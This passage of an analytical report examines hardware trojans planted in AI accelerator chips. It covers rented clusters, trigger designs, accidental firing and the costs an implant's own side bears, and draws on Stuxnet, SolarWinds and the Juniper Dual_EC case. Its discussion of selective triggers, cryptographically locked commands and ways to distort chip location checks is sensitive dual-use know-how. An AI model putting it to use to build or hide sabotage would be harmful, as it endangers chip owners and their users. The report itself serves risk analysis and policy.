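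BIS's authority to do this may be disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS once advised that export rules did not apply to the service of providing computing power, and that it had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in mid-January 2026, as Levi Li of DIGITIMES Asia reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but WilmerHale still called it "proposed" on 18 November. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power.

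A server maker's compliance files may now list a data centre's tenants before the servers leave the factory, whereas an ordinary shipping record lists only the data centre. An attacker who stole those files could choose machines by user. The files would be reliable only if the tenants had been honest, and smugglers who could stage a warehouse of dummy servers could presumably also give false information about tenants.

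### When a tenant moves out

Suppose an attacker wants to reach one AI developer and knows that the developer rents a cluster of 50,000 accelerators from a cloud company. The attacker implants all 50,000 before delivery. The developer also rents 50,000 clean accelerators elsewhere, and always uses clean chips to replace any capacity it gives up. Both ratios in the table are measured by use.

| What happens to the cluster | Implanted chips the developer uses | Coverage | Spillover |
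|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has all of it | 50,000 of 100,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Other customers take over 20,000 of the chips | 30,000 of 100,000 | 30% | 40% |
| The cloud company mixes it into a pool with 150,000 clean chips, and the developer rents 50,000 from the pool | about 12,500 of 100,000 | 12.5% | 75% |
| The developer leaves | 0 of 100,000 | 0% | 100% |

The attacker does nothing between the first row and the last. The chips do not move either, so someone tracking their location would see no change.

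Pooling hinders the attacker less than its 12.5 per cent coverage suggests, because large AI jobs run across many interdependent chips. A quarter of the pool's chips have implants, so a job on just 20 accelerators picked at random has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of avoiding them all. If one bad chip is enough to corrupt a job, the attacker can still harm the developer, but also risks harming everyone else who runs a large job in the pool.

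Something like the last row has already happened, though without implants. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own work. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, around 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If an attacker had implanted every chip in Colossus 1 to damage xAI, those chips would have made up about 49 per cent of xAI's capacity at the end of 2025. After the deal, xAI would have been using none of them, and they would have made up about 20 per cent of Anthropic's capacity if nothing else had changed. Anthropic was growing fast, so the actual share would have been smaller.

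An attacker at the foundry also has to guess the tenant well in advance. About four months pass between the foundry's work and shipment, and installation adds more time. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. The attacker could therefore be acting as much as seven months before the first tenant logs in, and the chips may stay in service for years after that. A tenant with a long contract for a whole campus is a much more predictable target than one that rents by the hour.

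Who suffers also depends on the payload. If the implant makes chips wear out early, the cloud company has to replace them, and the tenant may lose only the time needed to move to other machines. If it corrupts training runs, it hurts the tenant most. An implant that leaks model weights can take the tenant's weights only while they are on the chip, and after the tenant leaves, it will leak whatever the next customer loads.

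### When the target rents from the attacker's own side

A state's target may also be a customer of that state's companies or an ally's. For example, a Chinese developer might rent chips from an American cloud company in Virginia or from an allied country's cloud company in Malaysia.

Suppose the ally's cloud company owns 20,000 accelerators, the target rents 5,000 of them, and the attacker implants exactly those 5,000. The attack is perfectly selective if measured by who uses the chips. But the ally owns them, and they make up 25 per cent of its capacity, so the attacker's side is heavily exposed. Because the target uses these chips and the ally owns them, each implant raises both coverage of the target and the exposure of the attacker's own side.

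If the implant then destroys the chips, the ally loses its property. The hardware would cost $165 million, assuming eight accelerators per server and $264,000 per server, the price on the customs forms for the Shanghai data centre. The target would lose some work and probably stop paying rent. If the state never activates the implant, the chips return to the ally's stock when the lease ends, and the next tenant could be the ally's own defence ministry.

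The state also has easier ways to act against the target than tampering with chips, because the cloud company already controls the machines. The company can close the tenant's account, slow its jobs down or move them elsewhere. The November rule shows how a government can make the company act, by requiring a data centre to identify its tenants and get permission to keep serving them. A tenant that lost its machines might struggle to replace them. Epoch AI reports that tight supply had pushed up rental prices by around 30 per cent by May 2026.

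The US government's power over a provider depends on who owns the data centre and where it is. The government can give orders directly to an American company at home, but according to National Law Review, the November rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so it would need other powers there. Its main threat against a Malaysian company in Johor is to cut off future chips. That may be enough for a company that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia hardware, but it is a weaker threat against one that plans to close in a year.

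An implant would still offer secrecy. A tenant that loses its account knows immediately and can look for another provider, while a tenant whose training runs keep failing may blame its own engineers. The November rule does not authorise anyone to read a tenant's data or sabotage its work, and a cloud company might refuse to do either without a court order, or might reveal the request. A state could therefore prefer an implant if it wanted to steal from a tenant or mislead it without the provider's knowledge. If it only wanted the tenant to stop using the chips, an implant would be a slow and expensive way to do that.

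## Implants present everywhere but active only in chosen clusters

An attacker who cannot control which chips reach the target can put an implant in every chip of a product, with a trigger that activates it only in the target's machines. The trigger can respond only to information that reaches the chip's circuits, such as identity numbers, a clock, the calculations being run and messages from outside. It cannot use invoices, delivery addresses or rental contracts to identify the target.

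Nobody has publicly shown a trojan in a working AI cluster that activates only where the attacker chooses. But attackers have done something similar with software, and there are good records of how many machines they infected and how few of those they meant to target.

### Three software attacks

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that were able to contact the attackers' servers. It traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm looked for a particular industrial control system and reprogrammed the Siemens controllers that ran it. An early count from the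 security writer Bruce Schneier listed more than 50,000 infected Windows computers but only 14 infected Siemens control systems. Many of the 14 were in Germany, so the worm had also reached the type of equipment it was looking for outside Iran.

In the 2018 ASUS attack, known as ShadowHammer, the attackers put a backdoor into the update program that comes with most ASUS computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software installed it, and suggests that the worldwide total might be over a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimates roughly 500,000. The attackers targeted only machines whose network adapters had certain addresses, and Kaspersky recovered just over 600 of these addresses from the malicious files. If each address stands for one computer, the attackers targeted roughly one in 800 to one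 in 1,700 of the machines they reached.

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, around 0.6 per cent of 18,000.

| | Reached | Chosen | How the attackers chose |
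|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 100,000 computers | Five organisations attacked directly | The worm checked for a particular control system |
| ShadowHammer | 500,000 to over 1 million computers | About 600 adapter addresses | The program contained a list |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine agencies | People picked from the machines that reported back |

All three groups of attackers could change their plans after the first infections. The SolarWinds attackers waited for infected machines to report in before choosing which to target. ShadowHammer's target lists differed between versions of the update program, according to SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users*, so the attackers could add targets by issuing another version. Stuxnet's makers also released several versions, and infected machines passed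 updates to each other over local networks. One version infected its first machine only 12 hours after it was made.

A change made at a foundry takes about four months just to appear in chips that are ready to ship. If the attacker has chosen the wrong target, a new design will correct the mistake only in chips that the foundry hasn't made yet. An implant could in principle have some memory and accept new instructions later, but that would require more circuitry, which inspectors might find, and a way to send messages to the chip.

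### Device identity

The ShadowHammer attackers could list their targets in advance because ASUS computers already had their adapter addresses. A chip implant cannot carry a similar list of chip identity numbers, because the foundry prints the implant before anyone has decided which chips the target will get.

The attacker could pick a block of identity numbers in advance and try to steer those chips to the target, but it would then face the delivery problem that a fleet-wide implant was supposed to avoid. It could instead use a product label such as the H20's, but that identifies a national market, not a company. If it sent the list of identity numbers later, the trigger would also depend on a message from outside.

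An identity trigger misses any chip the target obtains through someone else, including smuggled chips with false records. If the target sells a listed chip, the trigger fires wherever the new owner uses it, because the chip keeps its identifying number. But a number stored in the silicon doesn't depend on an internet connection, and an ordinary software update won't change it.

Small physical differences between chips can also identify them. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, had the parts of a GPU race each other to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, they matched a run to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time with a single run and every time with two. They have not yet shown that the method works on a much larger fleet, or that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip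 ages or its temperature changes.

Fingerprints may help a regulator keep track of chips, if somebody records each one before the chip is sold. They don't let an attacker at the foundry limit an implant to chosen clusters, because the attacker would have to write the trigger before the chip and its fingerprint exist.

### Location

A location trigger would work better when chips are resold or smuggled, because it depends on where the chip is now rather than on who bought it. But a chip has no built-in way to determine its location. Nvidia's efforts to locate its own chips show roughly what an attacker would need.

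The usual proposal for locating a chip is to send it a message from a landmark, a trusted server in a known place, and time the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Landmarks in several places narrow the area down. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, so money isn't the main obstacle.

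For the method to work, the chip must be able to prove its identity, or a decoy could answer in its place. It must also be running and connected to a network, which rules out chips in transit or in storage. Finally, the landmarks must be close enough to give a useful estimate. The estimate is typically very imprecise but can be very precise if a landmark is close by, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into chips. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are about 25 kilometres apart, which adds roughly a quarter of a millisecond to a round trip, so a trigger meant for a cluster in one could easily fire in the other.

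The owner can also interfere. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a roundabout network route makes a chip seem further away, and that very fast private lines can make it seem closer to a landmark than it is. Using Tee and Happel's fingerprints to prove identity could add more uncertainty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by about 2,900 kilometres.

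Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool depends on the customer's cooperation, because the customer must install the server program that reports on the GPUs to a service Nvidia runs. Before the tool's release, TRT World reported that it would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to Nvidia, the released version can group machines by the location where the customer enrolled them. Hopper chips can use the tool, but signed identity checks are available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

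The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says it has tens of millions of GPUs in service, so the tool probably covers well under 1 per cent of them. The company said it would start requiring some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. It denies that its GPUs contain any hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

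If a chip's designer needs installed software, a network connection and a set of servers to locate it, a hidden circuit would need something comparable. It might use the result of an official location check, if one is running. Such checks may become common, because the Chip Security Act would require them for exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Whether an implant could use these checks would depend on how companies build them, and nobody seems to have studied that publicly.

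Even a perfect location trigger would miss a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia. In a shared data centre, it would activate the implant for every tenant.

### Date

A date trigger is simple, but it can't distinguish between owners, so implants set for 1 March would activate in every owner's chips that day. The date controls when the attack happens and gives the implanted chips time to pass their tests and spread. Stuxnet's makers instead used dates to limit the worm's spread. Its later versions were set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

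A trigger could take the date from the server's clock, which an operator can set wrongly, or count the chip's own running time. Counting running time is slightly selective, because it affects heavy users first, whichever side they are on. If the trigger is set to 10,000 hours of work, a chip that is busy 90 per cent of the time will reach the limit in about 15 months, and one that is busy 45 per cent of the time will take two and a half years.

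In theory, the attacker's side could use the warning to switch off or replace its machines before the date. But it would have to tell many people to stop using expensive chips and give them a convincing reason.

### Accelerated ageing

Some implants don't need a trigger because the damage builds up with use. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) examines one that makes a chip's arithmetic circuits wear out early. A sum is the same whatever order its inputs arrive in, so a saboteur can rewire some of the adders inside a multiplier to put more strain on certain transistors without changing any results. These transistors gradually slow down until the circuit no longer finishes its calculations in time, causing errors. The change adds almost no circuitry, and the chip works correctly when the manufacturer tests it.

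The researchers simulated this in a grid of multipliers similar to the one in Google's TPUs. After four years of use, average accuracy had fallen by 51 per cent for convolutional networks (a type often used for images), 26 per cent for networks that analyse graphs, and 14 per cent for transformers, the type used in today's large language models. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 64 per cent.

These results come from circuit simulations and ageing models. Nobody manufactured a tampered chip and ran it for four years, so the evidence is some way short of a demonstration on a production accelerator. According to the paper, the attack could extend to GPUs, but a data centre that noticed falling accuracy could replace the chips or run them at a lower clock speed, which gives slow circuits more time.

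The damage is also very hard to target. How fast a chip wears out depends on how hard its owner uses it, what data passes through it and small variations in manufacturing. Heidary and Joardar mention an earlier proposal that used statistical models to make chips fail within a chosen period, but note that it may work less well when workloads change. Becker and colleagues had made a similar criticism of earlier ageing trojans. Four years is long enough in AI that the target may have sold its chips by then, in which case the errors would affect the new owner, possibly an ally.

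### Workload

A workload trigger depends on what the chip is computing, so it follows the user. If a developer moves from one rented cluster to another that uses the same implanted product, the trigger can fire in the new cluster and stay dormant for whoever takes over the old one. No other built-in trigger follows the user this way. A workload trigger also works on an isolated network, because the workload itself is the signal.

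It is hard to design a trigger that only the target's work would set off. Large training runs at different companies involve much the same arithmetic, so a trigger that responds to big transformer models would fire at most of the leading developers. A trigger that responds to some peculiarity of one company's model would be much narrower, but the company might remove the peculiarity in its next version without knowing it mattered. Updates to the software that divides work between chips could also remove it. An attacker at the foundry has to predict all this months or years ahead. If the target publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, the peculiarity also spreads to everyone who runs the model.

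In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) made the match very precise by tampering with the model as well as the chip. They slightly changed an image-recognition model so that up to three of its neurons, the units that make up the network, responded unusually strongly to a chosen mark such as a red square. One hardware trojan detects that response, and a second then changes the model's answer. The altered model still answers correctly on clean hardware, even when the mark is present, and an ordinary model running on an altered chip never produces the response that sets off the trojans.

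The attack succeeded every time on three standard sets of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, and nearly every time on the larger ImageNet collection. Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed. Tests designed to find tampered models failed to catch the attack, as expected, since half of it was outside the model. The trojans added as little as 0.01 per cent to the hardware's area and power use.

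The paper's claim that the trojan is undetectable is weaker than its other claims, because Amgain and colleagues did not run any hardware detection tests. They argued that the tests were impractical and that normal differences between chips would hide such a small circuit. This is plausible, since 0.01 per cent is at the bottom of the range where Becker and colleagues say measurements start to miss trojans.

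HAMLOCK also covers a very different setting from an AI data centre. The paper explicitly excludes commercial GPUs and deals with small custom chips for devices such as cars and sensors. There, the customer gives its model to the hardware maker, who can alter the model and the chip to work together. A GPU runs whatever software its owner loads, and the same circuit may process millions of different neurons in a second, so it would be much harder for a trojan to detect the right three. A foundry worker also can't normally edit the models that customers will run years later. Someone who can edit a leading developer's weights could probably steal or sabotage them without altering the chip.

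The paper is relevant here mainly because it proposes splitting a trigger between the hardware and the model. An implant that needs a tampered model to activate it could be present in millions of chips and stay inactive in nearly all of them. Amgain and colleagues add that the hardware half could also require a particular time or situation, such as months of operation in a military system.

### A secret command from outside

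A trigger that waits for a command comes closest to giving an attacker what the SolarWinds attackers had, which was the ability to choose targets after installation. The attacker can take account of resale and new tenants, or decide not to attack at all. At the time of manufacture, the only thing the attacker has to predict about the target is how a command will reach it.

That exception is a large one, because an accelerator usually sits behind a server, the data centre's network and several layers of the operator's software. An update to any of these may block the command's route to the chip, and the attacker might not find out until the command fails. On an isolated network there may be no route at all. Symantec thought that Stuxnet's makers faced this problem. They could control the worm through a server on the internet, but the computers they were targeting probably had no connection,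 so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm and relied partly on removable drives to carry it in. An implant can't move between machines as a worm can, so someone or something else has to bring the command to it.

Commands can also reach the wrong chips. If the attacker sends one through a channel that many companies use, it may activate implants at all of them. To avoid this, the command has to specify its target in a way the chip can check, which again means relying on identity, location or workload. Anyone else who learns the command could also use it.

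### How the triggers hold up

| Trigger | After resale | When the target rents | On an isolated network | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Follows the chip to its new owner | Follows the chip, whoever the tenant is | Works | Usually works |
| Location | Stops if the chip leaves the area | Affects every tenant on the site | Fails without a reachable landmark | May lose its messages |
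| Date | Fires for any owner | Fires for any tenant | Works | Works if the chip counts its own running time |
| Workload | Depends on the new owner's work | Follows the tenant | Works | May stop recognising the work |
| Outside command | The attacker can adjust, if it knows about the sale | The attacker can adjust, if it knows the tenant | Fails unless something carries the command in | May lose its route |

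Most of the triggers that keep working without a connection are ones the attacker cannot revise. An AI developer that isolates its most important cluster is therefore fairly safe from commands and location triggers, but isolation does not protect it from a date or workload trigger that was already in the chip when it arrived.

An attacker can combine triggers to make them more selective. Take the earlier fleet-wide example of 1,000 chips, 60 of them in the target. Suppose one condition holds in 90 per cent of the target's implanted chips and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of everyone else's. The implant activates in 54 of the target's chips and 47 others, so spillover in activation is about 47 per cent of all active implants. If the attacker also requires a second condition that is equally accurate and independent of the first, the implant activates in about 49 of the target's chips and only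 two or three others. Spillover falls to about 5 per cent, while the attacker loses only about five of the target's chips.

Real conditions won't be that independent. A workload and a location could both match the wrong tenant if the target has just left a data centre and another developer with a similar model has moved in. Still, the software cases suggest that an attacker with good information can choose targets very narrowly, and a well-designed trigger in silicon might do the same while that information stays correct.

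But none of this removes an implant from anyone's chip. In the example, the attacker's side owns 400 chips, of which 300 carry the implant. With both conditions in place, the attacker would expect fewer than one of those 300 to activate by mistake. Its exposure would still be 75 per cent, the same as with no trigger, and it could lower that figure only by replacing the chips or not buying them in the first place.

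## How a widespread implant can harm the side that planted it

A dormant implant doesn't change how a chip works, so an attacker might accept having it in three-quarters of its own side's machines. But the implant can harm that side in four ways. It may activate by accident, or a rival may learn to activate it. If somebody discovers it, the attacker's side may have to replace its own chips, and customers may stop trusting that side's chip companies.

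Accidents and capture cause harm when the payload runs. Replacement and lost trust can happen even if the payload never runs, because owners and customers react to what they know or suspect about a chip. A more precise trigger therefore protects the attacker against accidents but not against discovery.

### Accidental firing

An implant fires by accident when its trigger condition occurs in a machine the attacker meant to spare. The payload then has the same effect as it would on the target's machine, such as corrupting a training run. The owner loses the work and, if it investigates the fault closely enough, may find the implant.

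Even a very rare coincidence becomes likely in a large enough fleet. Suppose 10 million chips carry an implant and run all year (8,760 hours), and each implant has a one in a billion chance of firing falsely in any given hour. The fleet would then average about 88 false firings a year. The one in a billion figure is invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of this rate for a trojan in an accelerator.

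10,000,000 × 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 87.6

The implant would fire by accident about 88 times a year. If the attacker's side owned 30 per cent of the implanted chips, as in the earlier fleet-wide example, about 26 of those accidents would affect its own chips.

| Chance of false firing per chip-hour | All 10 million chips | The attacker's 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 876 a year | 263 a year |
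| 1 in 1 billion | 88 a year | 26 a year |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9 a year | 3 a year |
| 1 in 1 trillion | One every 11 years | One every 38 years |

The calculation assumes that every chip runs all year and that the chance of an accident is the same for every chip in every hour. If the chips were busy only half the time, and the implant could fire only while they were working, there would be 44 accidents a year.

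Whether the chips fire independently affects how many fire at once, but not the average number per year. If accidents always struck 100,000 chips at once, an average of 88 chips a year would mean one accident about every 1,100 years, and it would hit a whole large cluster. Many AI companies run the same software, so a new release of a popular program could create the trigger condition in many machines on the same day.

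Isolated accidents would probably not worry a state much. The Shanghai customs forms list an eight-accelerator server at $264,000, so 26 destroyed accelerators would cost less than $1 million. A company with 100,000 implanted chips would have less than one accident a year on average, and might mistake it for an ordinary fault. Accidents become serious if many implants are triggered at once or if one chip's payload can damage a much larger system.

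An attacker can also make accidental firings negligibly rare by using a long secret command as the trigger. The calculation of accidental firings does not apply to date triggers or accelerated ageing, which affect the attacker's own side even when they work as designed.

### "Nobody but us"

Capture begins when a rival learns that the implant exists, perhaps by examining a chip, stealing documents or recruiting an insider. The rival then has to work out how to activate it, or change the trigger in chips that the foundry has not made yet. If it succeeds, it can use the implant against the side that planted it, and the more exposed that side is, the more damage the rival can do.

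The NSA has faced a similar problem with weaknesses in software and encryption. In *Nobody But Us*, a Hoover Institution essay, Buchanan contrasts this problem with the Second World War, when Germany used the Enigma cipher machine and American forces used a different one, SIGABA. The Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Governments now use many of the same operating systems, phones and encryption methods as their adversaries, so a weakness that exposes one side can expose the other.

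The NSA's answer was "nobody but us" (NOBUS). The agency would try to secure communications against every form of interception except those too difficult for anyone else to use. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that would take "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. He thought the agency had no ethical or legal duty to try to patch such a weakness.

This approach depends on guessing correctly what rivals can do, for as long as the weakness lasts. Buchanan thinks it worked well for a while but is failing as other countries become more capable. Failures may be overrepresented in the public record, since a weakness that no rival finds usually stays secret.

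Rivals can also steal a capability that they could not have developed. The NSA reportedly spent five years using EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it. Microsoft had already issued a patch after a tip-off, probably from the NSA. But a month after the tool was published, hackers used a modified version to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers, and parts of Britain's National Health Service had to shut down systems. The NSA had found this flaw, not planted it, but a stolen trigger for a hardware trojan would pose the same danger, and there would probably be no patch.

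### Dual_EC and the altered Juniper firewalls

The closest known case to a captured implant involves Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST made a standard. Encryption software uses random numbers to create secret keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains the weakness. Dual_EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point on the curve. The generator also has a secret number, *s*, which changes at each step. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q, and the x-coordinate of *s*P becomes the next *s*.

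Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

That person can turn an output into the next secret number and predict every later output. The output omits a small part of the x-coordinate, but in the case below only two bytes were missing, which left 65,536 possibilities to try. As far as anyone publicly knows, Dual_EC is secure against people who don't know *d*, which makes it a nearly perfect "nobody but us" weakness for whoever chose the constants.

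In 2008 the American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls, with its own value of Q. Juniper later said that a second generator processed Dual_EC's output, which would have blocked the attack. But a flaw in Juniper's code prevented the second generator from ever running in the default configuration.

In 2012 an intruder changed Q in Juniper's source code. Anyone who knew *d* for the old Q could no longer read the traffic, but the intruder presumably knew *d* for the new one. Juniper distributed the altered code in official releases until December 2015. The new output looked as random as the old, so testing it could not have revealed the change. Checkoway and colleagues installed their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypted its connections, confirming that the attack worked.

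The change may have exposed the American government, which widely used Juniper's equipment, according to *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. No victims other than Juniper were publicly known by September 2021, when Bloomberg published an investigation.

The mathematics and the changes to Juniper's code are well established, because outsiders could examine the released software. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker:

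- **The NSA and Dual_EC.** Buchanan states as fact that the NSA put a backdoor in the standard. Press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly support this, but the NSA has declined to discuss it.
- **The NSA and Juniper.** Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably behind the 2008 change. He points to its apparent compromise of Dual_EC, its secret work with companies to weaken American encryption, and its broad remit for collecting information. These show that the NSA had reason to be involved, not that it was, and he notes that Juniper denies having acted at its direction. Juniper said it had added Dual_EC at the request of a customer, which it did not name, according to SecurityWeek. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the US Department of Defense, citing a former intelligence official and three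 Juniper employees.
- **The intruder.** Bloomberg also attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who broke in.

It is also unclear whether anyone ever knew *d* for Juniper's original Q. If nobody did, the intruder created a backdoor from a design that made it easy, rather than taking over a working one.

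Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Wyden that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual_EC. That may be true of how the intruder got into the company's network. But once inside, the intruder needed to change only a constant and the expected result of a self-test. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a backdoor to a product without one generally takes much more extensive changes, which are easier to notice.

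A rival could not do the same to a finished chip whose trigger is fixed in its circuits. The rival would have to learn the original trigger or alter the design of chips not yet made. This makes such a trojan harder to take over than Juniper's software was. It is also harder to remove, because a software update like the one that fixed Juniper's firewalls cannot change a chip's circuits.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

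A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires American phone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can carry out court-approved wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, had broken into many of these networks.

The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA described the damage in a joint statement quoted in The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

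Critics of government backdoors often cite this case. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required. But in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily used them to get into the networks. At two companies, the official said, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

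Other reports suggest that the hackers did not need CALEA. They got in through flaws in Fortinet and Cisco equipment, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* describes a 2022 CISA-commissioned report that had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks.

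The official accounts show that foreign hackers reached surveillance systems built for the American authorities, but not that those systems made the break-in possible. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that rivals will look for a government's special access once they are in a position to do so, but weak evidence that such access lets them in. It is also an imperfect analogy for a trojan, because CALEA is a public law, whereas a rival would first have to discover that a secret implant existed.

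### A trigger with a cryptographic lock

An attacker could guard against capture by locking the trigger with strong cryptography, so that the implant responds only to a command that requires a secret key to create. The chip would contain enough information to check the command but not to produce one, so a rival could map every transistor and still be unable to activate the implant. Dual_EC supports this argument, since two Microsoft researchers explained its weakness publicly in 2007, but exploiting it still requires the secret number *d*.

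The lock works well against a rival that has only a chip to study, but the rival may steal the key. With an illustrative 5 per cent chance of losing the key each year, the chance of losing it within six years would be about 26 per cent. A software company can replace a stolen key with an update, but if the check is fixed in the silicon, the stolen key keeps working for as long as the chips are in service.

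Using the implant creates another risk, because the command has to reach the target's machines and somebody may record it on the way and reuse it. Restricting each command to one chip or one use would help, but it would make the implant more complicated and give inspectors more to find. The lock might also contain a mistake. A flaw in the code made Juniper's safeguard useless for years, and an attacker could not correct a similar flaw in chips already sold.

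Cryptography does little to stop a rival from triggering an implant that responds to a date or an ordinary workload, because the rival may be able to recreate those conditions without a key. It also does not stop a rival from publicising an implant that the rival cannot use.

### Replacing one's own chips

If someone finds the implant in any customer's chip, every owner of that product has to decide whether to keep using it. The attacker's government may believe that its own side is safe, but it cannot explain why without admitting that it planted the implant. Companies on its side would probably treat their chips as compromised, and the government might have to let them spend heavily on replacements.

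An update may not make the chips safe, because it can change the instructions a chip runs and its adjustable settings, but cannot rearrange its transistors. Companies did use updates to limit the damage from Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. An owner might likewise be able to switch off the part of an accelerator that contains an implant. This would not help if the chip needed that part for basic arithmetic, or if investigators could not be sure they had found the whole implant.

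Replacing 3 million accelerators, the attacker's share in the accidental-firing example, would cost about $99 billion at the Shanghai server price. Getting the new chips might be harder than paying for them. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC would lack the factory space to meet demand for another two years, and memory was scarce too. A company that wanted more wafers would have to take them from another customer.

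Phone makers are one possible source of wafers for replacement chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated that diverting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation. At that rate, replacing 3 million accelerators one for one would take more than four years. If each Rubin could do the work of three older chips, it would still take about 17 months, assuming enough memory and packaging capacity. Fewer phone wafers would be available to divert in 2027, when Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use 86 per cent of 3-nanometre output.

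The attacker's side would also have to compete for replacement chips with the target and third parties, which would want them at the same time. Before supplying any of them, the foundry would have to make sure that the new chips did not contain the same implant.

Efforts to remove suspect telecom equipment suggest how long this can take. The American government has committed billions of dollars to removing parts made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to Herald Business. But a congressional investigation found in 2026 that three banned Chinese phone companies still had equipment in American data centres, partly because regulators had never ordered them to remove it.

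Owners could reduce the harm by moving suspect chips to less sensitive work while they waited. They might also have been planning to retire the chips soon. An implant discovered five years after a product's release would therefore harm the attacker's side much less than one discovered in the first year.

### Losing trust in one's own suppliers

A supplier can lose its customers' trust even if its chips contain no backdoor. Customers hear that the chips may contain hidden controls and ask for proof that they are safe. The supplier may be unable to provide it, because inspectors can miss a well-hidden implant. Some customers then switch to another supplier, by choice or because their governments tell them to. The original supplier loses sales, and its home country may lose the influence that came with them.

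Nvidia faced such suspicions in China in the summer of 2025. Chinese regulators summoned the company over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. Nvidia denied that there was one, and nobody appears to have published evidence of one. But China had a reason to ask, because members of the US Congress had already proposed the Chip Security Act, and the White House confirmed that it was considering chip tracking.

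Nvidia responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that hard-wired controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while allowing the government to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia contrasts hard-wired controls with optional software that customers install knowingly, although it has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool.

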